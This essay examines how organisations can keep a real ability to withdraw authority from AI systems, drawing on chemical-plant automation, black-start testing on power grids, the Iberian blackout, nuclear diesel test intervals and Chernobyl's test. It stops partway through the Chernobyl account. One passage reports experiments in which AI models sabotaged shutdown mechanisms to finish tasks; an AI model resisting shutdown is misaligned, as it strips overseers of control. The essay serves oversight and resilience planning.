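# Testing the power to take authority back: drills, black-start tests and planned withdrawals of AI

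## Why an unused power to withdraw authority becomes doubtful

Revocation means taking back authority that someone has delegated to a person, an organisation or a machine. Organisations that hand work to AI systems usually keep the right to do this, and many will go years without using it. Older industries such as power grids, airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have the same problem with the powers and equipment they keep for rare occasions. Many of them rehearse those occasions because an idle arrangement can stop working without anyone noticing.

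An AI system at a chemical plant might run a distillation column, the tall vessel in which heat separates a liquid mixture into its parts. The shift supervisor has written authority to switch the AI off and a control that does it, but nobody on the shift has ever run the column without the AI. The supervisor can certainly end the AI's control, but it is much less certain how the column would behave over the next six hours.

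Some staff turnover would be enough to produce such a plant. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, announced that ENEOS Materials would formally adopt its AI controller at a chemical plant, after a trial in which the software ran a distillation column for almost a year. Before that, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), conventional controllers could not fully automate the column and operators set critical valves by hand. A fallback is whatever takes over after a withdrawal, whether people, simpler software, an older model or another supplier. In 2023 the plant had an excellent one, because it had people who had recently done the job. Those people will move on and retire, and their successors will start work when the AI is already running the column.

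### What revocation needs

Reclaiming a function from an AI is harder than switching the AI off, because it means doing the delegated work without the system, to a stated standard and for a stated time. A dependable power to withdraw authority requires a legal right to do so, a technical means of stopping the system, a working fallback, and someone willing to accept the consequences. Any one of these can be missing even when the other three appear sound.

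Legal rights tend to shift when organisations and contracts change. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law allocates the power to halt dangerous activity, gives an example from the EU's AI Act. A company that relabels or substantially modifies a high-risk AI system becomes its legal "provider", replacing the firm that trained the model and still operates it. The duty to act can therefore fall on the company less able to stop the system. A similar problem arises in process plants, where American federal law assigns emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". It is unclear what would qualify an operator who has only ever watched the AI do the work.

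Vendors now sell technical means of withdrawing an AI agent's authority. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes contract terms under which revoking an agent's authority also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of any sub-agents. Many existing controls are cruder. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between users and AI agents, found that limiting controls, where they existed, usually covered the whole capability. The design-software company Figma, for instance, disabled its Make Design feature for everyone. Such a control also makes rehearsal harder, because nobody can try a small withdrawal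 first.

Stopping controls are idle most of the time, so they are prone to hidden failures, which are faults in a standby that nobody notices until a test or a real emergency. Perez recounts how investigators in 2017 found malware in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which are meant to bring the plant to a safe state. They found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Generators that grid operators reserve for a black start (restarting a grid, or a generator, without electricity from outside) have also failed when needed. An AI system may also work against the stop. Perez reviews experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. In a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios, resistance to shutdown was nearer 16%. Even the lower figure supports Perez's conclusion that a stop should rest on controls the agent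 cannot alter.

### How the fallback wears away

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper mostly about process plants, is the classic account of how human fallbacks decay. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how hard to adjust and when, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again. This loss of ability after a machine takes over a task is called deskilling. At the imaginary plant, the operator who takes over might set the column swinging and then be unable to tell whether a fault or their own corrections caused it. Takeovers also usually happen when something has already gone wrong, so they demand more skill than normal running did.

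Operators who no longer run a process by hand also lose track of its current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time. Her longer-term worry was that automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Three decades later, a review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the ironies she described remained, although technology had become faster and more reliable.

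Organisations can lose a fallback through decisions that look routine. Writing about British financial firms, Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that a human fallback is "fictional" unless the firm staffs it, keeps its people competent to work without the AI, and exercises it often enough. In one of Shelby's illustrations, a firm puts an AI assistant in front of its customers and keeps a contact centre as the fallback. Each later cut to the contact centre saves money and makes the assistant harder to remove. In another, a firm replaces its rules-based software for monitoring transactions with a machine-learning model and then decommissions the old software, which leaves it nothing to go back to even if its risk register still lists a fallback.

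Sources disagree on whether any law forbids this. Shelby reads Britain's operational-resilience rules as already covering AI, because they require firms to keep important services within set limits of disruption. Perez examined continuity rules and AI laws and found none that requires the ability to deliver a service without AI. They can both be right, because a firm may be required to survive an outage but be free to rely on a second AI supplier instead of people.

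New dependencies are harder to spot than missing staff. On 4 October 2021 a command issued during routine maintenance at Facebook disconnected its data centres from one another. In a statement quoted by Network King, the company said that a bug had kept its tool for catching such commands from stopping this one. Communications of the ACM reports that employees could not log on to internal tools and engineers could not get into the data centres to fix the problem, so the repair depended on systems that the outage had disabled. A plant could create the same problem by letting one AI model run the column, draw up the staff rota and answer questions about the operating manual.

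### Capacity and willingness

An organisation that has the right to revoke authority, a working control and a sound fallback is able to revoke it, but may still choose not to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a related point about whole societies: delegation alone does not disempower people who keep effective decision rights and replacement options, and the danger is that those options stop offering a realistic way back.

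In *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, a brief talk drawing on her background in ecological risk, Tegan Maharaj (2025) argued that off switches do not work in practice without human backups. We would lose so much by switching off, she said, that "we probably won't do it unless we have backups". She listed AI-free zones, more diversity among the people with decision-making power, and human back channels as ways to ensure there is always a working human backup.

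Suppose a warning suggests that an AI system is about to cause $10 million of damage, and investigating it means switching the system off for three days. Without a fallback, each day off costs $1 million. A manager who weighs only the money will switch the system off only if the warning has more than a 30% chance of being right ($3 million divided by $10 million). If a fallback cuts the daily loss to $100,000, the threshold drops to 3%. The manager has the same legal right and the same off switch in both cases, but with a fallback will use them on much weaker evidence, and so probably much earlier.

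Maharaj offered no data, and two of Perez's cases suggest that a backup is not enough. Pilots on an unstable approach to a runway are supposed to break off, climb and try again. They have the authority, the means and a well-understood alternative, yet they do so in only about 3% of cases. In February 2026 an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing. For more than twenty minutes riders passed him on the staircase alongside, and nobody pressed the marked stop button, though they had nothing to lose by doing so. He died ten days later. Willingness evidently includes recognising that it is time to act and that one is the person to do it. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. A single incident proves little, but it suggests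 that practice and reminders may be part of the remedy.

Falling back on weaker AI could also avoid some of the disruption of a withdrawal. *Idea safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that regulators require providers to keep safer, less capable models ready for use when they shut a dangerous one down, much as hospitals must have backup power. This would not help if the problem lay in a supplier or data centre that both models shared, and it would not improve the plant staff's skill at working the valves.

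### What a drill adds, and how far each kind reaches

A drill is a rehearsal of withdrawal or recovery, anything from a discussion round a table to a live test. The most demanding kind is a planned withdrawal, in which a working system in live use is switched off to test the fallback or to limit dependence. Drills reveal hidden failures while there is time to repair them. They also keep skills in use, which is why Bainbridge suggested giving operators hands-on control for a short period in each shift. Drills can also influence the people who see them. A supplier that has seen a customer manage for a week without its product has reason to believe the customer could leave, and staff who have seen a supervisor switch a system off without being punished know that they may do so too. This effect on onlookers is an inference from ordinary bargaining and office life, not a measured result. *Proving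 human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts a fallback as real only if managers have seen for themselves, in at least some exercises, that their teams can run the system safely and to standard with the AI off.

ENEOS handed over control of its column in stages. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes training on a simulator, then a period in which operators reviewed the AI's recommendations, and finally autonomous control. Operators can also take a function back in stages, and emergency planners already have a graded series of exercises for this. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), runs from seminars and "tabletop" discussions up to full-scale exercises, in which people and resources may mobilise as if the incident were real. FEMA uses "drill"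 more narrowly, for practising a specific function in a single organisation. For computer systems, the American security guidance reproduced in Truyo's *IR.L2-3.6.3* mentions both "parallel" simulations, in which the standby runs beside the working system, and "full interrupt" simulations, which take the working system down. Applied to the plant, these schemes give roughly four stages.

| Rung | What happens at the plant | What stays untested |
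|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Supervisors talk through a withdrawal | Whether the off switch works, whether anyone can run the column, how long each step takes |
| Simulation | Operators run a simulated column by hand, in real time | The real valves, and any fault the simulator's builders did not foresee |
| Partial live test | Operators run one real column for one shift, with the AI ready to resume | Tiredness over several days, and withdrawal from every column at once |
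| Full live withdrawal | The whole plant works without the AI for a stated time | Withdrawal without notice, or in the middle of another emergency |

The gap between the top and bottom rungs is large. According to FEMA's *Types of Training and Exercises*, a tabletop exercise uses no equipment, deploys no resources and introduces no time pressure. It can usefully reveal that two managers each believe the other holds the authority to switch the system off, but not that the switch doesn't work.

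Tests higher on the ladder usually have greater coverage, meaning that they would reveal a larger share of possible failures, but not always. Facebook had long run "storm" drills that took a service, a data centre or an entire region offline (Facebook, 2021). Such drills test failover, which moves a service from a failed or disconnected system to a standby. The company credited them with helping it bring services back smoothly after the October 2021 outage. But the outage took down the backbone, the network that connects the data centres, and no storm drill had ever simulated that.

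### The case against drilling

Drills cost money, and more realistic ones cost more. FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises* shows that exercises take more planning and training time as they test a wider range of capabilities. A firm that rehearses withdrawal also pays to keep people and software it otherwise would not need, and gives up some of what the AI earns. It therefore makes sense to rehearse selectively and skip minor uses, such as an AI that drafts the canteen menu. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), which studies how repeated AI use affects people's abilities, warns that someone can stay formally "in the loop" while losing the practical capacity to intervene. But it does not call for maximal human independence, and it accepts that people can delegate some functions with little consequence.

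The more serious objection is that a live withdrawal could be dangerous. A chemical process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and Perez points out that an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent. A live withdrawal at the plant would therefore have to be an orderly handover to trained operators, with a safe shutdown sequence in reserve. But fear of unnecessary stops can also be dangerous. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it expected pranksters to press them and injure riders. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them.

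Drills can also give false reassurance, because an organisation can pass an easy one and become less careful than before. Bainbridge noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so simulator training has to teach general strategies instead of set responses. She also thought it was a mistake to artificially raise the rate of computer failure to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting the system. Her warning is an argument against surprise drills in which managers fake a malfunction, but a weaker one against an announced withdrawal, which does not mislead operators about how reliable the AI is.

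If managers refuse a live test because they think it too dangerous to let their operators run one column on a quiet day, with extra staff present and the AI ready to resume, they have little reason to expect the same operators to manage in an emergency. They still need not run the test, because its risk is immediate and the emergency may never come. They might reasonably buy a better simulator first, or keep the next column under manual control for longer.

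## Power grids: testing the generators that restart a dead network

Grid operators can't shut down a whole country's grid to check that it would restart, so they rehearse a black start in parts. They test single generators on the real equipment and practise much of the rest on simulators. They carry out a full restart only after a grid fails, as it did in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Two earlier winter storms in the United States showed how extreme cold affects power stations, including some that operators were counting on for a restart. These events give a rough check on how well passing a test predicts performance in a real emergency.

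### How a dead grid restarts

Most large power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and control systems must run before the main generator turns. They normally draw this power from the grid, so after a total blackout the first generators to run must be able to start without it. Grid operators choose these black-start units in advance. Some operators pay for the service and pass the cost on to customers, while others, as in Spain, rely on a legal duty to provide it. Hydroelectric plants suit the job because they need little power to open a gate and let the water through. Some of the gas-fired units surveyed in NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) use a small on-site diesel generator to start. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability standards for the continent's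 main grids.

Once the unit is running steadily on its own, operators connect it to a dead power line and bring the line up to voltage. The voltage on a long, lightly loaded line tends to rise, and a single generator can only do so much to hold it down. If the voltage climbs too far, protective equipment disconnects the line or the generator, and the operators have to start again. If the voltage stays within limits, the line carries power to a second, usually larger station, which uses that power to start its own pumps and fans. The two stations then form an island, a piece of grid that runs separately from the rest.

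Operators next add customers in small blocks, because adding too much too soon can black out the whole island. Supply and demand have to match from second to second, and when a new block pushes demand above supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls. On an island with 100 MW of generation, a 20 MW block of homes is a fifth of the total. On the full Spanish grid, which was carrying 25,638 MW when it failed, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, the same block would have been less than a thousandth.

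Power may therefore reach a neighbourhood's substation long before customers there are reconnected. In its June 2025 report on the blackout, the Spanish government distinguishes three moments: when a point on the grid regains voltage, when enough generation is available to serve it, and when the distribution company reconnects its customers. Some users also get power ahead of others. Nuclear plants need it for their cooling and safety equipment even when they are shut down, and NERC wants restoration plans to identify the gas facilities that supply black-start units.

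Meanwhile, other black-start units build their own islands. To join two islands, operators match their voltage and frequency and line up the timing of their alternating currents before closing the switch between them. A bad match can damage generators or bring both islands down. Once joined, the larger island is steadier and can take on bigger blocks of customers.

### What a black-start unit has to pass

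In the United States, NERC's standard EOP-005-3 requires each transmission operator, which runs the high-voltage grid in its area, to write a restoration plan. A reliability coordinator, which oversees a wider region, must approve it. Under Requirement 7 (R7), each black-start unit must be tested at least once every three calendar years. The test must show that the unit can start while isolated from the grid or, if it is designed to stay on through a blackout, that it can keep running when disconnected from the grid. The unit must also be able to energise a bus, the heavy conductor that links a station's generators to its lines. If the tester cannot try this live, they may confirm it indirectly, for instance by checking the circuit that closes the switch. The transmission operator decides how long each test must last.

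A unit can therefore pass without energising a long line, starting another station or supplying any customers. It can also pass on a mild day in May and then have to work during a January freeze two years later. Stopping short of a full restart is reasonable, because testing on a real line takes it out of normal service and testing with real customers puts their supply at risk. The limited test is still useful, and NERC points out that it also familiarises staff with a procedure they would otherwise almost never carry out.

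The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, covers more stages of the restart, with separate tests for starting, energising a line and carrying load. ERCOT also uses unscheduled and unannounced tests. An owner who knows the date can replace a weak battery, put the best crew on shift and try the engine the week before, so the unit may be in better shape for the test than it will be in a blackout. Bainbridge's objection to faked failures has little force here, because the crew learns at once that it is taking a test.

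Surprise tests have spread less than one might expect. After Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, federal investigators wanted the follow-up study to consider whether tests like ERCOT's would make other grids more reliable in extreme cold. NERC published that study in November 2025, and none of its nine new recommendations calls for unannounced testing. NERC does ask grid operators to consider checking black-start units more often, perhaps every year before winter.

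### Two winter storms

In February 2021, ERCOT had to cut off customers to keep the Texas grid from collapsing. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC, found that 1,045 generating units in Texas and the south-central states had stopped, lost output or failed to start, about four times each on average. For more than two days, ERCOT was missing an average of 34,000 MW of generation, nearly half its record winter demand. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected with the power cuts.

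If the grid had collapsed, the black-start units would have had to work in the cold that was already disabling other generators, and many would have relied on the same strained gas supply. The inquiry called for a separate study of the Texas units, and that study appeared in December 2023.

Evidence on black-start units is more specific for Elliott, which struck the eastern half of the country. Investigators found that 155 designated black-start units, with a combined capacity of about 19,000 MW, had outages during the storm. Of these, 119 burned natural gas.

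That number is alarming but easy to misread. The 155 units failed in ordinary running, while the eastern grid stayed up, and nobody asked them to restart it. A unit that broke down on the first night of the storm might have been ready by the second. The count also can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing how many designated units the area had. If there were 200, most of them failed at some point, but if there were 1,000, about 85% came through without an outage.

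Black-start units may look more dependable in ordinary running than they would be in a blackout. In freezing weather, a power station depends on electric heaters and other equipment to keep its pipes and instruments from icing up, and a blackout can cut power to that equipment. NERC found no clear criteria in restoration plans for how long a black-start unit can sit idle below freezing before it needs extra protection. Its cold-weather standard, EOP-012-3, does not specifically address the loss of power to freeze-protection equipment. So a unit that got through Winter Storm Elliott with its heaters on might fail to start after several hours without them.

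Having more than one unit is also less reassuring in a storm. Suppose a restoration plan relies on two units, and each fails to start one time in twenty. If the failures are independent, both units will fail once in 400 attempts. But if every failure comes from trouble on a shared gas pipeline, both will fail one time in twenty, and the second unit adds nothing. Testing each unit separately on quiet days would not reveal the difference. NERC found that only a limited number of the organisations it surveyed had criteria calling for more than one gas connection.

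### Fuel, water and telephones

Start-up tests leave out much that happens outside the power station, including the delivery of fuel. Of the 79 organisations that responded to NERC, 42% lacked a firm contract for their fuel, its transport, or both. Customers with firm contracts get their gas first when supplies run short, so these organisations' generators could be among the last to receive it in a winter blackout. Several respondents assumed that gas would still be available in the first hours. A blackout might free some up by cutting off other users, but NERC knew of no analysis that supported the assumption.

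Gas supply also depends on electricity, because some of the compressor stations that push gas through pipelines run on grid power. A blackout could therefore cut off the fuel that generators need to restart the grid. A similar circular dependence delayed Facebook's repairs in 2021. Not every pipeline depends on the grid in this way. One gas company told NERC that 97% of its main compressor stations burn gas and have backup generators, and that its stations could run on batteries for up to 36 hours.

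About half of the surveyed units can burn a second fuel, such as oil, as a backup to gas. Owners most often store this fuel on site. Most of these owners run their black-start tests on the main fuel, and only a few reported having tested a start on the second. At least one unit has to start on gas before it can switch to its second fuel, so it could not help restart a grid that had lost its gas supply. NERC did not count how many owners test the switch.

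The owners also largely decide how long the stored fuel should last. Only three of the 11 regional coordinators had criteria for the amount of backup fuel or the minimum running time, and theirs ranged from 12 to 16 hours. If that is not enough to restart the surrounding grid, the owner needs another delivery, and most respondents had not looked into how a blackout would affect their supplier's ability to make one. Owners might also struggle to place the order, because black-start units and their fuel suppliers communicate mainly by landline, email and web-based services. Only one unit reported a backup satellite link to its main suppliers.

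Smaller dependencies can stop a unit too. Some gas turbines need purified water to stay within their pollution limits, and the water system can freeze. Others might need permission to exceed those limits, so NERC advises owners to check that they could still get a waiver during a blackout. Restoration plans can also lose a unit for reasons unrelated to its reliability. The New York Power Authority plans to retire small gas plants in New York City, some of which can help restart the grid. It expects other resources to take over that role, including a new transmission line bringing power from elsewhere. The line needs no fuel in the city, but it can help only if there is power to spare at the other end.

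NERC relied largely on survey answers from organisations it had selected, and the study was not meant to enforce NERC's rules, so the percentages are not precise national estimates. But respondents had little reason to invent weaknesses, so their admissions are fairly credible.

The study recommends that grid operators consider regular test starts on the second fuel, every year or before each winter, and tests of how long the changeover takes. It also recommends that they look for chances to do the second-fuel starts in extreme cold when practical. Where it isn't, NERC accepts a tabletop exercise as a way to find gaps in the procedures. This is a large concession, because a tabletop exercise can't reveal whether the oil in the tank has turned to gel.

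Testing in the worst weather is the most informative, but there is a serious case against it. The grid needs every available generator during a cold snap, and a unit undergoing an isolated test supplies no customers. If the test damages the unit, customers could lose its output for the rest of the storm. A test on an ordinary freezing night, when the grid has generation to spare, would provide some of the same information at much lower risk. The managers of the chemical plant could make a similar compromise by having operators run the column by hand during a routine change of feedstock, which is harder than steady running but much safer than waiting for a fault.

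### The restart of Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed after a rapid rise in voltage caused generators to disconnect one after another. The restart was much easier because the rest of the European grid kept running, apart from a brief disturbance in south-west France. According to a preliminary chronology from ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European transmission operators, France re-energised a line into Spain at 12:44, and a connection from Morocco followed at 13:04. Several Spanish hydroelectric plants had begun their own black starts by about 13:30.

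Spain's restoration plans divided the country into seven zones, each relying on hydroelectric plants that could start without power from the grid. In practice, according to the Spanish government, the restart centred on three islands: Catalonia and the Basque Country, which relied on France, and the south, which relied on Morocco. Smaller islands grew from hydroelectric plants in the north and west. Power Peak Digest counts eight working islands by 15:30. Operators had to restart the southern island after an unexpected disconnection on the Moroccan side. They began joining the main islands at 17:49 and had linked Catalonia to the Basque Country by 19:53.

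The Spanish government's figures show how slowly customers came back at first.

| Local time | Load restored in Spain (MW) | Share of expected demand | Supply from France (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:07 | 31 | 0% | 31 |
| 16:30 | 1,905 | 8% | 1,375 |
| 18:30 | 3,943 | 16% | 1,685 |
| 20:30 | 9,146 | 35% | 1,685 |
| 22:30 | 12,751 | 48% | 800 |
| 02:00 | 16,118 | 78% | 20 |
| 07:00 | 25,794 | 99.95% | 1,057 |

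Four hours after the collapse, Spain had restored only 8% of expected demand, and the supply from France equalled 72% of that restored load. Much of the early recovery was not a black start in the strict sense, because it used electricity from outside. Recovery sped up once the islands merged, and the restored load more than doubled between 18:30 and 20:30.

The Spanish government reports that several plants with a legal duty to provide a black start, which means starting without outside power, could not do so stably. They joined the system only after power reached them from another electrical island, and this slowed the rebuilding of the grid's backbone. The published version redacts the details, so the public cannot learn which plants failed or why.

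Portugal had less help because its only land border is with Spain. It had two black-start plants, the hydroelectric dam at Castelo do Bode and the gas-fired station at Tapada do Outeiro. The grid operator called on them at 12:35 and 12:43, according to PAC World, but both failed at first. ENTSO-E's chronology puts the successful starts at 16:11 and 17:26, so Portugal had no working black-start plant for more than three and a half hours. Power from Spain arrived at 18:36 and sped up the rest of the restoration. Portugal finished restoring its transmission grid at 00:22 and Spain at about 04:00.

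Problems with remote control and communications also delayed the restoration. Some Spanish distribution companies could not operate substations remotely, even after power had returned to them, and had to send crews by road. The crews then had trouble communicating with their control centres. Both problems could have gone undetected even if every black-start unit in the country had passed its test that morning.

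Many experts nevertheless admired the restart. The Spanish government called it exemplary, and heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that observers considered the recovery a masterstroke for an outage of that size. Spain had more ways to restart than it needed, so when several plants failed to start, the recovery slowed but didn't stop. Spain can't count on the same margin next time. If the blackout had spread across France, the two most helpful connections would have been dead, and the plants that could not start alone would have mattered much more.

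It is harder to tell whether the failed starts were a failure of testing. That depends on when each plant was last tested and what the test included. If the plants had recently passed, the tests were poor predictors. If they had skipped their tests or neglected known faults, the problem was enforcement. The Spanish government proposes penalties for plants that do not meet their restoration duties, which would help mainly if the problem was enforcement. It also wants to let newer technologies provide black starts.

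ENTSO-E's expert panel published its final report in March 2026. The accompanying ENTSO-E briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), lists black-start capability, testing, communication and reconnection among the subjects of the recommendations. According to Digital Substation's summary, the recommendations include mandatory black-start tests every three years or after significant changes to a plant's automatic voltage regulator or protection systems.

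The three-year interval matches the American one. Retesting after equipment changes may be the more valuable part of the rule, because a test result applies only to the plant as it was that day. A new protection setting can make a generator disconnect during a start that worked the previous spring, and with a fixed schedule alone, nobody would have a reason to check until the next test was due. Organisations that depend on AI would need to judge which changes justify repeating a drill. At the chemical plant, a new version of the AI would be a weak reason to repeat a manual-control drill if the column and its valves had stayed the same, but a new valve or the retirement of an experienced operator would be a strong one.

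## Nuclear plants: how often to test emergency power, and the test at Chernobyl

A fault that develops in a black-start unit the day after its test can stay hidden for nearly three years. Nuclear plants test their emergency generators much more often, because a reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and if the grid fails, on-site diesel generators have to power the cooling pumps. American plants have logged thousands of diesel starts a year since the 1990s, which provides good evidence on how often to test a standby and how well tests predict performance in emergencies. Tests can also be dangerous, as when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a test of emergency power.

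### How often to test

In *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Golay (2005) derives the standard formula for the fraction of time a standby generator is broken. Suppose the generator develops hidden faults at random, averaging λ per year, and operators test it every T years and repair whatever they find. A fault is equally likely to appear at any time between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. With λT faults per interval, each lasting T/2, the generator is broken for about λT/2 of the time.

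Each test also takes the generator out of service for a time τ, which costs a further τ/T. The average unavailability U is therefore:

U ≈ λT/2 + τ/T

A longer interval raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when its slope, λ/2 − τ/T², is zero, which gives T = √(2τ/λ). The two terms are equal at that interval.

Take a generator that develops one fault every ten years (λ = 0.1) and is out of service for a day at each test (τ = 1/365 of a year). The best interval is √(2 × 0.00274 / 0.1) = 0.234 years, or about 85 days, and the generator is then unavailable about 2.3% of the time. Other intervals do worse:

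| Test interval | Lost to hidden faults | Lost to testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.1% | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| 30 days | 0.4% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 85 days | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| 1 year | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| 3 years | 15.0% | 0.1% | 15.1% |

Weekly tests leave this generator about as unreliable as tests every three years. Small errors in choosing the interval matter little, since halving or doubling the best interval of 85 days raises the total only to 2.9%. This helps because few organisations know λ accurately. The formula overstates the loss at long intervals (the exact total for three years is nearer 14%). It would also overstate the loss for a black-start unit that runs in ordinary service, where many faults show up without a test. Drills for people need a different version of the formula, because it assumes that faults arrive at random, whereas human skill fades gradually.

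Plants with two generators can gain more by testing them alternately. If operators test both on the same day, both reach their highest chance of being broken at the same time, just before the next test. Golay's comparison implies that evenly staggered tests make the average chance of finding both broken three-eighths lower, with no extra testing. This assumes that the two fail independently, which they may not if they share a fuel tank.

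### What a routine test misses

The calculation so far assumes that the routine test reveals every fault. Suppose instead that it reveals only 60% of faults, and a full test every five years reveals the rest. The other 40% arise at a rate of 0.04 a year and stay hidden for an average of two and a half years. They alone make the generator unavailable for 0.04 × 5/2 = 10% of the time, which brings the total to about 12%.

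Extra routine tests can't reduce that 10%, even if they are free and happen every day. A full test every year would cut it to 2%, plus the time the test takes. So an organisation with a frequent but shallow test should usually spend any extra money on a deeper one. The chemical plant would be in this position if its managers tried the AI's off switch every month but never asked anyone to run the column.

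Plants combine shallow and deep tests. One set of technical specifications published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires staggered tests of the diesel generators and, at least every 18 months, a transfer of the safety equipment from one outside power supply to another. Operators do the transfer while the reactor is shut down, when a mistake is less dangerous. If they lose the backup power, the same rules give them 72 hours to restore at least two diesels, after which they must begin taking the reactor to a cold shutdown.

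### How the diesels perform

The assumed rate of 0.1 faults a year is realistic. In the Idaho National Laboratory report *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, Ma (2023) counted 290 failures among 234 emergency diesels from 2013 to 2022, or about 0.12 per diesel per year. Each diesel started about 17 times a year, mostly for tests. At that failure rate, the formula gives a test interval of one month if each test takes the diesel out of service for about three and a half hours.

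A diesel that starts may still not run for long enough. *System Study* (Ma, 2025) reports that in 2024, 8 of 3,828 starts failed, as did 9 of 3,325 attempts to take on load. Six more failures came in 7,589 hours of running after that. These figures imply about a 0.5% chance of failing to start or take load, and a further 1.8% chance of stopping during the rest of a 24-hour run. A one-hour test would therefore miss most of the failures expected in a 24-hour run. Diesels were also out of service for testing, maintenance or repair for about 1.45% of the time that reactors were running, so in an emergency a diesel was more likely to be out of service than to fail to start.

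Over 95% of the starts in these records were tests, and the diesels might perform differently when voltage is really lost. Ma checked this using real losses of voltage from 2003 to 2022. None of 597 starts failed, compared with 1.3 failures expected from the industry's average rate. One of 347 attempts to take load failed, compared with 1.1 expected, and the diesels failed four times in 5,346 hours of running, compared with 6.3 expected. The real runs averaged about 15 hours, much longer than the tests.

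This is much better evidence for testing than the Iberian blackout provided. It is not conclusive, because zero failures in 597 starts is compatible with a true failure rate more than twice the average. The diesels probably do well because plants test them often and because the tests, in which the engine starts, takes load and runs, resemble the emergency more closely than a black-start test does.

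Finding a fault early matters because repairs are slow. Half of unplanned diesel outages last longer than about 15 hours, and Ma's review judged that operators could not have recovered 14 of every 15 failures.

### When testing causes failures

According to Golay, testing a generator wears it, uses fuel and can introduce new defects. He considers human error typically the most important source of trouble, such as a technician leaving a valve in the wrong position or taking the wrong generator out of service. If one test in a hundred leaves a disabling fault that only the next test will find, the generator is unavailable 1% of the time for that reason, however often operators test it, because it is out of action for one whole interval in every hundred.

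Wear is different because it builds up with each test. American plants used to test their emergency diesel generators with cold fast starts, which take an engine from rest to full speed in seconds, because an emergency might require one. But in July 1984 the NRC told reactor operators in Generic Letter 84-15, *Proposed Staff Actions to Improve and Maintain Diesel Generator Reliability*, that its staff had determined that these starts were causing "premature diesel engine degradation". The NRC gave operators 90 days to describe how they avoided such tests or planned to reduce them.

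Gustafson and Kotowski, in *Maintenance concepts for Emergency Diesel Generator sets in nuclear power plants*, blamed many of the engines' ageing problems on a routine of fast starts, rapid loading, short runs and long idle periods. The Oyster Creek plant had decided to cut its cold fast starts from monthly to quarterly once it had installed newer governors, which control engine speed. Later NRC guidance eliminated cold fast starts and reduced "accelerated" testing, in which a diesel with a poor record was tested more often. The extra tests could wear the engine further, causing more failures and therefore more tests.

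Gentler tests may miss faults that appear only when a cold engine has to reach full speed at once. Oyster Creek compromised by keeping the harsh test but running it less often. If withdrawing AI exhausts staff or disrupts customers, an organization could make a similar compromise by scheduling frequent short periods of manual work and an occasional longer one to find problems the short ones miss.

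### The test at Chernobyl

If Unit 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, lost its outside power supply, its pumps had to keep water moving through the reactor while the emergency diesel generators started. A turbine keeps spinning for a while after its steam is cut off, so the designers planned to use that momentum to power the pumps. The unit went into service in December 1983 without a test of this plan. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, gives this history. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published it with two Soviet investigations attached.

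A trial on Unit 3 in 1982 had already failed because the slowing turbine could not supply suitable current for long enough. Engineers tried again with modified equipment in 1984 and 1985. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the voltage fell too quickly in the 1985 test, so the plant planned to try new voltage regulators in April 1986.

Operators began lowering the reactor's power at 01:06 on 25 April. They planned to run the test at about 700 MW of heat. At 14:00, with the reactor at about half power, they isolated the emergency cooling system, as the test programme required. The grid controller in Kiev then asked them to postpone the test. The reactor ran at half power for another nine hours with its emergency cooling still off.

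The operators resumed lowering the reactor's power at 23:10. At 00:28 on 26 April, during a switch between two automatic control systems, the power collapsed to about 30 MW. Investigators could not establish why. Xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core and holding back the chain reaction. To raise the power again, the operators withdrew most of the control rods, which also absorb neutrons. By about 01:00 they had reached 200 MW, far below the planned level, and they decided to run the test there.

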